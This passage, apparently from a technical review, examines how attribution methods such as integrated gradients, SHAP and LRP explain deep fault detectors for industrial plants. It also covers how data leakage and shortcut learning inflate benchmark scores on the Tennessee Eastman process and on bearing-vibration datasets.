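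The simplest method is the gradient, the rate at which F changes when one input changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the gradient can miss an input that matters. Suppose F has a single input, equals that input from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger values. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason F is 1. The gradient of an alarm score is also zero once the score has reached its maximum.

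Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the input now gets a score of 1.

The baseline determines what the attribution scores explain. They explain why the network's output differs from its output in normal operation when the baseline is the average of normal readings. If the baseline is instead a typical recording of the sticking-valve fault, IDV14, they explain why the network's score for IDV4 is higher today than in that recording. Leaving the baseline at zero while feeding in raw readings makes the comparison with a reactor at 0 °C, which is not useful.

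Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley's averaging over orders to a model's inputs and called the result SHAP. For n inputs,

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs that do not include i. The value v(S) is the network's expected output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the others are "removed". A network can't run with missing inputs, so the method replaces the removed ones with values from other data, usually recordings of normal operation.

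Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose F is the smaller of two readings, the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual readings are 1 and 3, so F rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to the actual readings, the first reading is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients give it the whole 1. Shapley values give each reading one half, because F stays at 0 until both have changed from 0 to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

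Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It starts with the output score and splits each neuron's share, or relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one added:

Rᵢ = Σₖ [xᵢwᵢₖ / Σⱼ xⱼwⱼₖ] × Rₖ

Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k. If two inputs add 6 and 2 to a neuron with relevance 4, they receive relevances of 3 and 1. The formula contains no explicit baseline, but Lundberg and Lee note that it amounts to setting the reference activity of every neuron to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input, because the scores depend on how each network computes its output.

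| Method | The question it answers about the network |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | If all inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, how much of the change in output comes through this one? |
| Shapley values | On average over all orders, how much does the expected output change when this input receives its actual value? |
| LRP | If every neuron passes its score back in proportion to what each input added, how much reaches this sensor? |

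All of these questions are about F, and the formulas contain no equation of the plant, so none of the methods can distinguish the two faults in the three-variable chain.

### What it means to remove an input

There are two ways to fill in the removed inputs. Observational removal draws them from data in which the remaining inputs have their actual values, which preserves correlations between sensors. Interventional removal draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the remaining inputs' values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with observational removal but approximated it with interventional removal, which is easier to compute.

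Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that features should be removed interventionally, as SHAP's approximation does, rather than observationally, as its definition does. Their example is a function F = X1 that ignores its second input, X2. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal. When both are 1, observational removal gives each a score of 0.25, because learning X2 reveals X1. Interventional removal gives 0.5 to X1 and 0 to X2. In a plant with two thermometers on one reactor, observational SHAP could therefore send an operator to a thermometer that the detector never uses.

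Janzing and colleagues treat the network as a causal system of its own, in which the inputs are causes and the output is the effect. They distinguish the true property of an object from the number fed into the algorithm, and their intervention changes only the number. Under IDV4, replacing the number for the wide-open cooling valve with its normal value may well lower the alarm score, but closing the actual valve would overheat the reactor. A SHAP variant called "interventional" therefore does not show whether a repair would work.

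Interventional removal also has drawbacks, and *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) sets out both sides of the dispute. Breaking the correlations means running the network on combinations of readings that the plant never produces, where its output may be arbitrary. Interventional removal also gives no credit to an input that the network doesn't use but that causes one it does, which can mislead an operator who wants to know what to change.

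Observational scores, on the other hand, depend on which inputs someone lists. Let F = X1 + X3, and let X2 be an unused copy of X3. Suppose each reading is 0 or 1 with equal probability and X1 is independent of the others. When all three are 1, X1 scores 0.5, while X2 and X3 score 0.25 each. Dropping X2 from the list raises X3's score to 0.5, although the network has not changed. Sivill and Flach propose giving one joint score to inputs that interact, whether in the data or in the model. The operator would see a single score for, say, a whole cooling circuit.

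### Giving causes their credit first

If the causal order of the variables is known, another option is to use asymmetric Shapley values, which keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If X2 merely copies X1, X1 gets all the credit and X2 gets none. These values look well suited to root-cause analysis.

Asymmetric Shapley values can still favour the later variable, as Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*. In one of their examples, X2 = X1 + 2Y, where X1 and Y are independent disturbances with mean 0 and variance 1, and the quantity to explain is (X1 + X2)². This equals (2X1 + 2Y)², so the two disturbances matter equally. If both are 3, X2 is 9 and the result is 144, compared with an average of 8. Learning X1 alone raises the expected value from 8 to 40, so X1 gets 32. Then learning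 X2 raises it from 40 to 144, so X2 gets 104.

The squaring causes the problem. Much of the result exists only because the two disturbances occur together, and the method assigns that joint part to whichever variable comes last. Kelen and colleagues find that for a product of two independent variables with zero mean, the second gets all the credit on average. An autoencoder's alarm score is a sum of squares, so a detector could easily have this problem.

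Their analysis assumes observational removal and mainly concerns models that predict a number. They prove that, under certain conditions, the asymmetric values behave as intended for generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each input. Deep detectors are rarely built this way, and leaving out interactions between sensors usually loses some accuracy. The method also needs the causal order in advance, which is a problem under feedback control.

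### Inputs that help without being affected

A suppressor is an input that carries no information about the fault by itself but improves detection when combined with another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a simple case:

x₁ = z + η
x₂ = η

Here z is the state to detect (+1 for damaged, −1 for healthy), and η is a disturbance unrelated to z. For a motor, x₁ could be the vibration measured on its housing and x₂ the floor vibration caused by a neighbouring machine. The best detector computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers z exactly.

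A damaged motor is measured at two moments, and the floor contributes +3 at the first and −3 at the second. With a baseline of zero, which is also the average of both readings, integrated gradients, interventional SHAP and LRP all give the same scores.

| Floor vibration | Housing reading | Floor reading | Score for housing | Score for floor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 4 | 3 | +4 | −3 | 1 |
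| −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | +3 | 1 |

At the second moment, the floor sensor appears to be the whole reason for the alarm, while the sensor on the damaged motor appears to count against the alarm. Both scores correctly describe the detector's arithmetic, but an operator who inspects the floor will find nothing wrong.

Wilming and colleagues derive the scores for a more general version, in which the noise in the two inputs is partly correlated. The suppressor's score is non-zero whenever the noise is correlated at all. Observational removal does not fix this. Keeping only the top scores does not fix it either, because in some settings the detector's weight on the suppressor is more than twice its weight on the informative input. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already found in a simulation that SHAP and LRP failed to reject suppressors.

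The proof covers a linear model with two inputs and assumes that the suppressor is independent of the fault. Its definition of importance also requires that an input be statistically associated with the target. Someone who wants to know what the detector uses would reject that definition, because the detector does use the floor sensor. But it is a sensible minimum requirement for someone looking for the fault.

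Some methods pass the test because they account for correlations in the data. The simplest computes the covariance between each input and the detector's output. In the example, this covariance is zero for the floor sensor. The check can rule out irrelevant sensors, but it can't separate a cause from its symptoms, since both vary with the fault.

### Limits that apply to whole families of methods

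In general, a score does not even show how the network would respond if one reading changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if F is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

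For example, two detectors might each read one sensor, with a baseline of 0 and an actual reading of 10. Detector A's score rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 between those readings. Detector B's score rises from 0 to 1 at a reading of 8, then falls to 0.8 at 10. Completeness requires the sensor's attribution to be 0.8 for both detectors, even though a slightly higher reading would raise A's score and lower B's.

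The theorem makes this general. It assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value, and that the baseline data include some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the actual reading with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Then, for any two local behaviours an engineer might want to distinguish, there are models with each behaviour and identical attributions. Any test based on the attribution alone satisfies

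specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the test's success rates at recognising each of the two behaviours, measured on the worst model in the class, and a coin toss achieves the same rates.

In a fault detector, a positive attribution score for the valve signal therefore doesn't prove that a smaller valve opening would lower the alarm score, nor does a score of zero prove that the network ignores the sensor. Both limits concern the network's own behavior, apart from any question about the plant.

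The theorem is a worst-case result, so attributions may still be informative for some trained detectors, and for a linear model they are exact. But SHAP and integrated gradients also performed close to random guessing in most of Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on eight standard datasets, though none of these datasets came from machines or industrial plants.

To find out whether the detector depends on a reading, they recommend testing the network directly by changing that reading many times and recording the output. If the network's output cannot change too abruptly, the number of trials needed has a known bound. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 evaluations detect a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time without false positives. A computer can do this quickly for a small network, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary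 together.

Correlated sensors create a separate problem when a detector is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of inputs by overall importance to a model can at once be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, which here, unlike above, means that it orders every pair. The proof assumes that training can produce two equally good models, one relying more on the first of two correlated inputs and the other relying more on the second. A ranking that stays the same must then be wrong about one of the models, unless it ranks the two inputs as tied.

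Two thermometers on one reactor could easily form such a pair. A maintenance team might see one ranked first in January and the other in February, after a routine retraining, though nothing in the plant had changed. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many trained models and reporting ties. The reconstruction-based scores in the two-sensor PCA example, both 9, were such a tie.

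*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution scores for single inputs fail even for very simple functions when the inputs include one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can avoid the problem.

### Auditing a detector and narrowing a search

Defenders of attribution can accept all of this and reply that it was never meant to name a cause. Sundararajan and colleagues present integrated gradients partly as a tool for debugging networks, and for debugging it helps that the scores describe the model. Suppose a bearing detector gets most of its score from a frequency that no part of the bearing can produce. The engineer has good reason to suspect that the detector learned something about the test rig, and can confirm this without a causal model of the bearing by filtering out that frequency and running the detector again.

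Suppressors can mislead even an audit. A high score for the floor sensor could mean that the detector treats floor vibration as a sign of damage, or that it correctly subtracts the vibration from the other signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use an input only to remove unwanted variation from others. The engineer can distinguish these cases by varying the floor vibration in both signals together. If the detector subtracts it correctly, its output will not change.

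The second defence is that a list of sensors can shorten a search. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues describe this as the purpose of contribution plots, which let operators concentrate on a few variables and require no data from past faults. For IDV4, a list headed by the three affected sensors would narrow the operator's search from 52 variables to three. None of the three is the root cause, but all belong to the reactor's cooling circuit, and an operator who measures the temperature there will soon find that the cooling water is too warm.

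This defence is convincing as long as the operator uses the list only to choose which region of the plant to inspect. But it depends on symptoms appearing near the cause, which smearing, correlated sensors and feedback can all prevent. If the condenser's cooling water is at fault and the controllers respond mainly at the reactor, the top three sensors could all be on the reactor, and the operator would inspect the wrong unit.

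## Benchmark tests: how deep networks reach high accuracy

Training rewards a classifier only for giving the correct label a high probability, so the network can rely on features that would not help an operator find the fault.

### What training rewards

*A Compact CNN-Transformer Model for Robust Fault Diagnosis in Large-Scale Chemical Processes* (Pal, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes one Tennessee Eastman classifier in detail. Each run of the simulated plant has 500 readings of the 52 variables, taken three minutes apart, and the fault starts after the 160th reading. A window of 50 readings, or two and a half hours, slides along the run one reading at a time, so each input to the network is a 50-by-52 grid of numbers.

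The first layer has 64 filters, each covering three consecutive readings. At reading t, a filter computes

hₜ = σ(W₀xₜ + W₁xₜ₋₁ + W₂xₜ₋₂ + b)

Here xₜ holds the 52 values at time t, the W's are weights, b is a constant, and σ is typically a function that replaces negative results with zero. Suppose a filter has a weight of +1 on the latest reactor temperature, −1 on the temperature two readings earlier, and zero on everything else. Its output is the rise in temperature over six minutes. Training starts from random weights and may arrive at a similar filter without anyone writing it by hand.

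Six minutes is too short to recognise a slow drift, so the network also has to combine information across the window. Pal and colleagues use a transformer, which gives each moment a weighted average of information from all 50 readings and computes the averaging weights from the data. In an LSTM network, the running memory does this job:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

The new memory cₜ is a fraction fₜ of the old one plus a fraction iₜ of new content gₜ. The network recalculates both fractions at every reading. If fₜ stays at 0.99, about 90 per cent of the memory remains after ten readings, or half an hour. If it stays at 0.9, only 35 per cent remains.

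The training program compares the network's answer with the label using the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. For a weight that connects a feature h to class k in the last layer, the slope of the loss is

(pₖ − yₖ) × h

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The program moves the weight in the opposite direction. A feature therefore gains weight for a class if it is active when that class is present and the network is not yet confident. Whether the feature reflects a cause, a symptom or a quirk of the test rig does not enter the formula, and a feature with large values gains weight faster.

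A network can detect IDV4 from the wide-open cooling valve, even though the valve position is only a symptom of the fault. It could use an artefact of the data just as well. In the CWRU bearing recordings, the healthy bearings are available only at 48,000 readings per second, while many of the damaged ones are available at 12,000, so Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, converted the healthy recordings to the lower rate. If such a conversion leaves any trace in the signal, a network can use that trace instead of the damage to separate healthy from damaged bearings.

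### Scores on the Tennessee Eastman process

Ahang and colleagues collected dozens of published scores for the simulated plant. The table shows seven of them, along with the result from Pal and colleagues.

| Detector | Faults counted | Measure | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | All 21 | Classification accuracy | 80.10 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 20 | Recall | 95.04 |
| Deep belief network | All | Detection rate | 97.33 |
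| Convolutional network with LSTM | 10 selected faults | F1 score | 98.73 |
| Three-layer LSTM | All | Detection rate | 99.49 |
| Adversarial autoencoder with independent component analysis | All except 3, 9 and 15 | Detection rate | 99.52 |
| Convolutional network with attention | 1 to 5 | Detection rate | 99.6 |
| Convolutional network with transformer (Pal and colleagues) | All except 3, 9 and 15 | Classification accuracy | 99.92 |

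The survey's scores do not form a ranking, because the columns headed "average accuracy" contain different measures. The abbreviation FDR is also ambiguous. The survey's list of metrics defines it as the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, which should be low. But the text reports FDRs above 90 per cent as good results, which makes sense only if FDR means the fault detection rate, the share of faulty readings that trigger an alarm.

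A detection rate can be much higher than a classification accuracy. A detector that raises an alarm for every IDV4 reading but always labels the fault IDV14 has a detection rate of 100 per cent for IDV4 and a classification accuracy of zero. A detector that raises an alarm for every reading, faulty or normal, also has a detection rate of 100 per cent, so the detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

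A detector's score also depends on which faults are included. One detector in the survey, an autoencoder followed by an LSTM, averages 91.9 per cent over the first 20 faults and 96.8 per cent when IDV9 and IDV15 are left out. If every fault counts equally, its average on those two faults must be about 48 per cent.

Pal and colleagues say they left out IDV3, IDV9 and IDV15 because these faults produce readings almost like those of normal operation. Leaving them out is common, and missing a fault that hardly disturbs the plant may do little harm. But researchers disagree about how hard these faults are. The survey includes an autoencoder that classifies the three with 95.75, 99.25 and 98.75 per cent accuracy, and another, designed for unlabelled data, that averages 50.04 per cent on the same three plus IDV21. The scores alone do not show how much of the gap comes from a better network and how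 much from an easier test.

Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons across papers. Pal and colleagues trained their network and an LSTM on the same data with the same settings, and assigned whole simulation runs to either training or testing. Their network reached 99.92 per cent and the LSTM 99.86. This tiny difference is probably real, because the scores varied by only a few hundredths of a percentage point over five repeats.

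The few remaining errors also differ in importance. The new network misclassified one IDV12 sample as IDV5. Both faults concern the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, so the operator would still go to the right place. It also misclassified six samples of IDV13, a drift in the speed of the reactions, as IDV16, which probably concerns heat transfer in the stripper. That error would send the operator to the wrong unit, but each misclassified sample lowers the accuracy by the same amount.

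### Detection delay

An alarm that comes hours after the fault began may be correct and still be useless. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2023) defines the detection delay as

δ = μ − τ

where τ is the moment the fault starts and μ is the moment after which the detector's answer no longer changes. If the fault starts at reading 160 and the alarm becomes permanent at reading 168, the delay is eight readings, or 24 minutes on this plant. Waiting for a stable answer matters because a detector can raise an alarm, withdraw it and raise it again.

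Networks trained only for accuracy can be slow to detect faults. If the training recordings are long and the fault is well under way, a network can label them correctly from the late, obvious symptoms, so training does little to make it learn the faint early ones. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* addresses this by training on short windows. On Tennessee Eastman data, an LSTM trained this way reached 95 per cent accuracy in a fifth of the time the best ordinary approach needed. The window length needs careful tuning, since a window that is too short leaves out slow changes.

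The way researchers label windows can completely hide a delay in detection. Pal and colleagues label a window that spans the start of a fault by whichever state fills most of it. With 50 readings per window, the correct label stays "normal" until more than 25 of them come from after the fault began, which takes about 75 minutes. A detector that raised the alarm after ten minutes would therefore lose accuracy.

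A faster detector can also be less accurate. Ahang and colleagues describe an adversarial autoencoder that detects faults sooner than a standard variational one, but its average detection rate of 78.55 per cent is among the lowest in their survey. Another autoencoder has an average delay of 24.2 minutes and a detection rate of 94.7 per cent. Most entries in the survey's summary tables give no delay, so an operator who needs a warning within ten minutes cannot use the tables to choose a detector.

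### How test data leak into training

A ten-second bearing recording yields many windows, and researchers often shuffle all the windows before splitting them into training and test sets. If neighbouring windows overlap, the network sees part of the test data during training.

Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, ran the same network on the same data using three splitting methods. One dataset follows a bearing until it fails. Nobody measured when the damage began, so the researchers defined the classes as the first 55 per cent of the run, the next 25 per cent and the last 20 per cent. Splitting overlapping windows at random produced an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, because the task became matching each test window with its near-copy in the training data. When the researchers cut the run into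 separate blocks before making any windows, accuracy was roughly 20 to 60 per cent, which they consider the genuine figure.

Researchers can overlook this in their own work. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its software shuffled windows with 50 per cent overlap, and that only a later audit revealed the mistake. The corrected version holds out a whole operating condition for testing, so no recording contributes to both the training and test sets.

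That correction removes the near-copies, but the same physical bearing can still appear in both the training and test sets. The CWRU experimenters ran each damaged bearing at four loads. If a network is trained on three of those loads and tested on the fourth, it can learn to identify the individual bearing and output the label it was trained to give that bearing. Vieira and colleagues therefore argue for a bearing-wise split, which puts all recordings of a bearing in the same set.

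The condition-wise split is much easier to defend for healthy data than for damaged bearings. A plant monitors the same machine for years under changing loads, so a detector may well learn what is normal for that machine. But a maintenance team replaces a damaged bearing once they have identified it, and the next damaged bearing will be one the network has never seen.

Leakage-prone splits are the norm in this literature. Earlier reviews cited by Vieira and colleagues found them in 40 of 41 CWRU studies. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues, 2024) found that only six of 55 studies using the Paderborn recordings dealt with leakage properly. Ten others were likely to be affected, and the remaining 39 fell in neither group.

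Vieira and colleagues then checked 18 papers from 2025, ten drawn at random from one leading journal and eight from elsewhere. Eight papers split their data at random, nine split by condition, and one gave no details. None reported a bearing-wise split. Five of the 18 reported 100 per cent accuracy, and the lowest figure was "above 94 per cent". The sample is small and partly hand-picked, but it shows no sign that the practice is declining.

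### A simulation with a known ceiling

A high score on real recordings may come from an easy task rather than from leakage, so Vieira and colleagues simulated a task for which they could calculate the best possible accuracy.

The dataset contains 48 simulated bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples each. Three features carry information about the fault. Each averages 1.5 in faulty bearings and 0 in healthy ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Another 48 features, one per bearing, identify the individual bearings. These have a much larger base value of 8 and carry no information about faults in general.

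The best honest method averages the three fault features and raises an alarm above 0.75, halfway between the two means. Averaging reduces the noise to 1/√3, or 0.577, so the threshold lies 0.75/0.577 = 1.30 standard deviations from either mean. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore

Φ(1.5 × √3 / 2) = 90.30 per cent

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. No method can do better on new bearings.

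When the test samples came from the training bearings, two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a decision tree, both exceeded this ceiling. They could do so only by using the identity features, which reveal the label of any bearing in the training set. Leakage also changed which classifier looked better. Logistic regression was more accurate on the leaked test, but the decision tree was more accurate on new bearings when the training set contained at least four bearings.

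Training on more bearings improved the scores on leak-free tests and reduced the effect of the leak. With many bearings, memorising each one helps less, and the features they share become more useful.

### The same network on familiar and unfamiliar bearings

Earlier studies had found that accuracy falls under a stricter split. Wheat and colleagues measured drops of more than 40 per cent. But a bearing-wise split usually leaves fewer bearings for training, so the network might do worse because it has learned from less varied examples. To rule this out, Vieira and colleagues trained a convolutional network, then changed only the test recordings.

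The performance measure was the macro AUROC. For one fault type, the AUROC is the chance that a segment with the fault gets a higher score than a segment without it, and the macro AUROC averages this over the fault types. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The third dataset in the table comes from the University of Ottawa, where experimenters recorded 20 bearings when healthy, with weak damage and with strong damage.

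| Dataset and input | Unseen bearings | Training bearings in a new condition | Unused parts of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paderborn, raw signal | 53.2 | 85.9 | 98.2 |
| Paderborn, frequency spectrum | 53.3 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| CWRU, raw signal | 66.4 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| CWRU, frequency spectrum | 62.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Ottawa, raw signal | 91.8 | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| Ottawa, frequency spectrum | 74.8 | 81.2 | 90.1 |

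On the Paderborn data, the same network is almost perfectly accurate on bearings included in its training but close to chance on new ones. Less varied training cannot explain the difference, because the training is identical across each row. The Paderborn experimenters repeated each recording 20 times, and testing on repetitions not used in training gave accuracies of 98.3 and 99.9 per cent.

The CWRU figures are harder to interpret. Each combination of fault type, size and location in CWRU comes from a single bearing, so the unseen bearings also had pits of a size missing from the training data, which may explain some of the drop. CWRU also has only one pair of healthy bearings, so it can't support a completely clean test of healthy against damaged bearings.

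The gaps are smallest for Ottawa, partly because the "new condition" there was more severe damage and only some of the test recordings came from training bearings. Another likely reason is that each Ottawa bearing appears both healthy and damaged, so a network cannot infer the label by recognising the bearing.

### Honest scores on unseen bearings

Vieira and colleagues also tuned several detectors properly and tested each on 100 divisions of the data, with no bearing in both the training and test sets. On Ottawa, the deep network scored highest, with a macro AUROC of 93.1 per cent. On CWRU it reached 74.5 per cent, while a random forest, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, reached 84.4 per cent. The random forest used hand-designed features, including the strength of the envelope spectrum at the frequencies expected from the bearing's geometry.

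The envelope spectrum also raised the deep network's score on Paderborn, from 59.5 per cent with the raw signal to 80.2 per cent, above the random forest's 69.7 per cent. Vieira and colleagues suggest that specialised inputs of this kind make memorising individual bearings less of a problem.

False positives remain a practical problem even with the best of these scores. When set to catch 90 per cent of each fault type, the Ottawa network gives false positives for 6.5 per cent of segments without inner-race damage and 46.3 per cent of those without cage damage.

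The original Paderborn paper by Lessmeier and colleagues, however, reported 98.3 per cent accuracy with separate bearings for training and testing, and at least two later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them, and the reason is unclear.

A second group independently found low scores on unseen bearings. In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026) defined six fixed tests in which something changes between training and testing. They scored detectors with macro-F1, which combines missed faults and false alarms for each class, then averages the results across classes. A perfect score is 1.

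| What changes | Best deep network | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|
| CWRU: load and speed | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| CWRU: sampling rate | 0.363 | 0.233 |
| CWRU: fault size | 0.512 | 0.401 |
| Paderborn: operating condition | 0.537 | 0.491 |
| Paderborn: artificial to natural damage | 0.637 | 0.634 |
| Paderborn: individual bearings | 0.326 | 0.355 |

The splits keep whole recordings together, but the load test still uses the same bearings for training and testing. Its perfect score is therefore consistent with the CWRU results in the previous table. On unseen Paderborn bearings, the best deep network scored 0.326, while guessing among four equally common classes would score about 0.25. This test held out only one bearing per class, so one unusual bearing could change the result considerably.

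The sampling-rate test is hard partly because of how the researchers set it up. An engineer would normally convert the recordings to a common rate first, but the researchers did not. They also kept the window at 2,048 readings, so a window at 48,000 readings per second covers a quarter as much time as the windows the network trained on.

A network can also score poorly on bearings it was trained on. The Paderborn operating-condition test uses the same bearings for training and testing, but the network was trained at the higher shaft speed and tested at the lower one. It scored 0.537. *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (2025) explains that changes in speed can alter the signal so much that they obscure the fault pattern. Decker and colleagues also saw recall fall at unseen speeds.

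Some of the newest papers make more careful claims. *Lightweight Time-Frequency Vibration Sensing for Consumer Device Condition Monitoring* (2026) splits the Paderborn data by bearing but still splits the CWRU data by load, because the CWRU data do not identify bearings consistently. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026) also splits CWRU by operating condition and states that this does not test independent bearings. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes a similar check for computer networks, comparing random splits with splits that keep each recording session entirely in the training set or the test set.

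### Shortcuts that survive an honest test

Separating the bearings makes an accuracy figure more believable, but it doesn't show which features the classifier used. Suppose one Tennessee Eastman classifier recognises IDV4 by the brief rise in reactor temperature, and another by the lasting change in the cooling valve. Both could label every test run correctly and so get the same score. If engineers later retune the controller to hold the temperature more tightly, the first classifier may start missing the fault while the second continues to work.

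Researchers call the worst cases Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that audits have repeatedly found such shortcuts in highly accurate models. A clean split does not protect against a shortcut that is present throughout the dataset. Vieira and colleagues give the example of electrical interference present in every fault recording and absent from every healthy one.

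Detectors trained only on normal data have the same weakness. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) argued that in these detectors it comes less from the data than from the structure of the model. In a larger study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), a group that included some of the same researchers, measured how much harm a shortcut can do in industrial inspection.

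One study tested a detector on photographs of products such as bottles, pills and pieces of wood. The detector, which is not a deep network, compares each new image with images of flawless products and adds up the squared differences over all pixels. On five product types it reached an F1 score of 0.92 and missed 4 per cent of the defects. Layer-wise relevance propagation showed that most of the anomaly score came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from fine-grained detail in the background.

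Kauffmann and colleagues then changed the software that shrinks the images to a method that smooths them properly. This improved image quality without changing any defects, but the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose to 26 per cent. The fine background detail had been adding to every image's anomaly score. Without it, the scores of many defective products fell below the alarm threshold. The original test could not have revealed this, because the training and test images had gone through the same software.

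A deep detector called PatchCore, which has several safeguards against irrelevant detail, also lost accuracy after the change. An autoencoder's reconstruction error is a sum of squares too, so replacing a noisy sensor with a better one could make a plant's detector less sensitive in the same way. The inspection study did not test this on sensor readings. An engineer can test it with little effort by filtering harmless noise out of some recordings of known faults and counting how many alarms disappear.

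## Tests of explanations against known faults

When researchers switch on a fault in a simulated plant or damage a bearing on purpose, they know where the fault started. They can then apply an attribution method to a trained detector and compare the highest-ranked sensors with the fault's known origin. Few published tests are that strict. More often, researchers judge whether the ranked list looks reasonable.

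### Integrated gradients and SHAP on the same classifier

Gravanis and colleagues applied both methods to their LSTM classifier of Tennessee Eastman faults. They averaged each variable's attribution over the first 100 samples after the fault began, then normalised the results, so the published scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the plant's 53 variables. A score of 5 is therefore five standard deviations above the mean, and a score near zero means the variable's contribution was about average, though not necessarily zero.

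| Variable | IDV11, integrated gradients | IDV11, SHAP | IDV8, integrated gradients | IDV8, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 | −0.39 | 0.93 |
| Reactor cooling-water valve | 5.01 | 4.00 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Reactor cooling water, outlet temperature | 2.11 | 0.65 | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Compressor work | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling water, outlet temperature | 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.24 | 2.28 |
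| Stripper temperature | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.27 | −3.19 |
| Share of A in the reactor feed | −0.18 | −0.34 | 0.39 | −0.13 |
| Share of B in the reactor feed | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.27 |
| Share of C in the reactor feed | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

IDV11 is a random variation in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. Both methods pick out the same three variables, all from the reactor's cooling loop, and no other variable scores above 0.4. An operator with either list would go to the right part of the plant, but these variables also stand out for other faults that act on the reactor.

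IDV8 is a random variation in the proportions of A, B and C in feed stream 4. The classifier recognises it with 99 per cent accuracy, but the explanations differ. Integrated gradients point to the reactor's cooling water and its valve, while SHAP points to compressor work and the cooling water at the separator.

Both methods highlight variables downstream of the fault. Stream 4 passes through the stripper and joins the other feeds and the recycled gas on the way to the reactor. When its composition varies, the reactions release more or less heat, so the controller adjusts the cooling valve and the water leaves the reactor at a different temperature. Integrated gradients ranks the valve and the water temperature highest. The gas leaving the reactor also changes, which affects how much heat the next cooling stage must remove and how much work the compressor does to recycle the gas, and these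 are the variables SHAP highlights. An operator who followed either list would inspect equipment that works properly.

The plant has analysers for A, B and C in the combined feed to the reactor. Their measurements are the most directly related to the fault, but neither method gives them a high score. One likely reason is that the analysers report less often than the thermometers and with more noise, so the network could reach 99 per cent accuracy more easily from the symptoms.

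Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be more informative in this case because the two variables it chose deviate further from normal than the two chosen by integrated gradients. They expect the largest deviations near the root cause because the controllers absorb deviations elsewhere. This argument is weak for a plant under feedback control, because the controllers can also move the deviation away from the root cause. An engineer who trusted the argument could also rank the variables by deviation without using the network.

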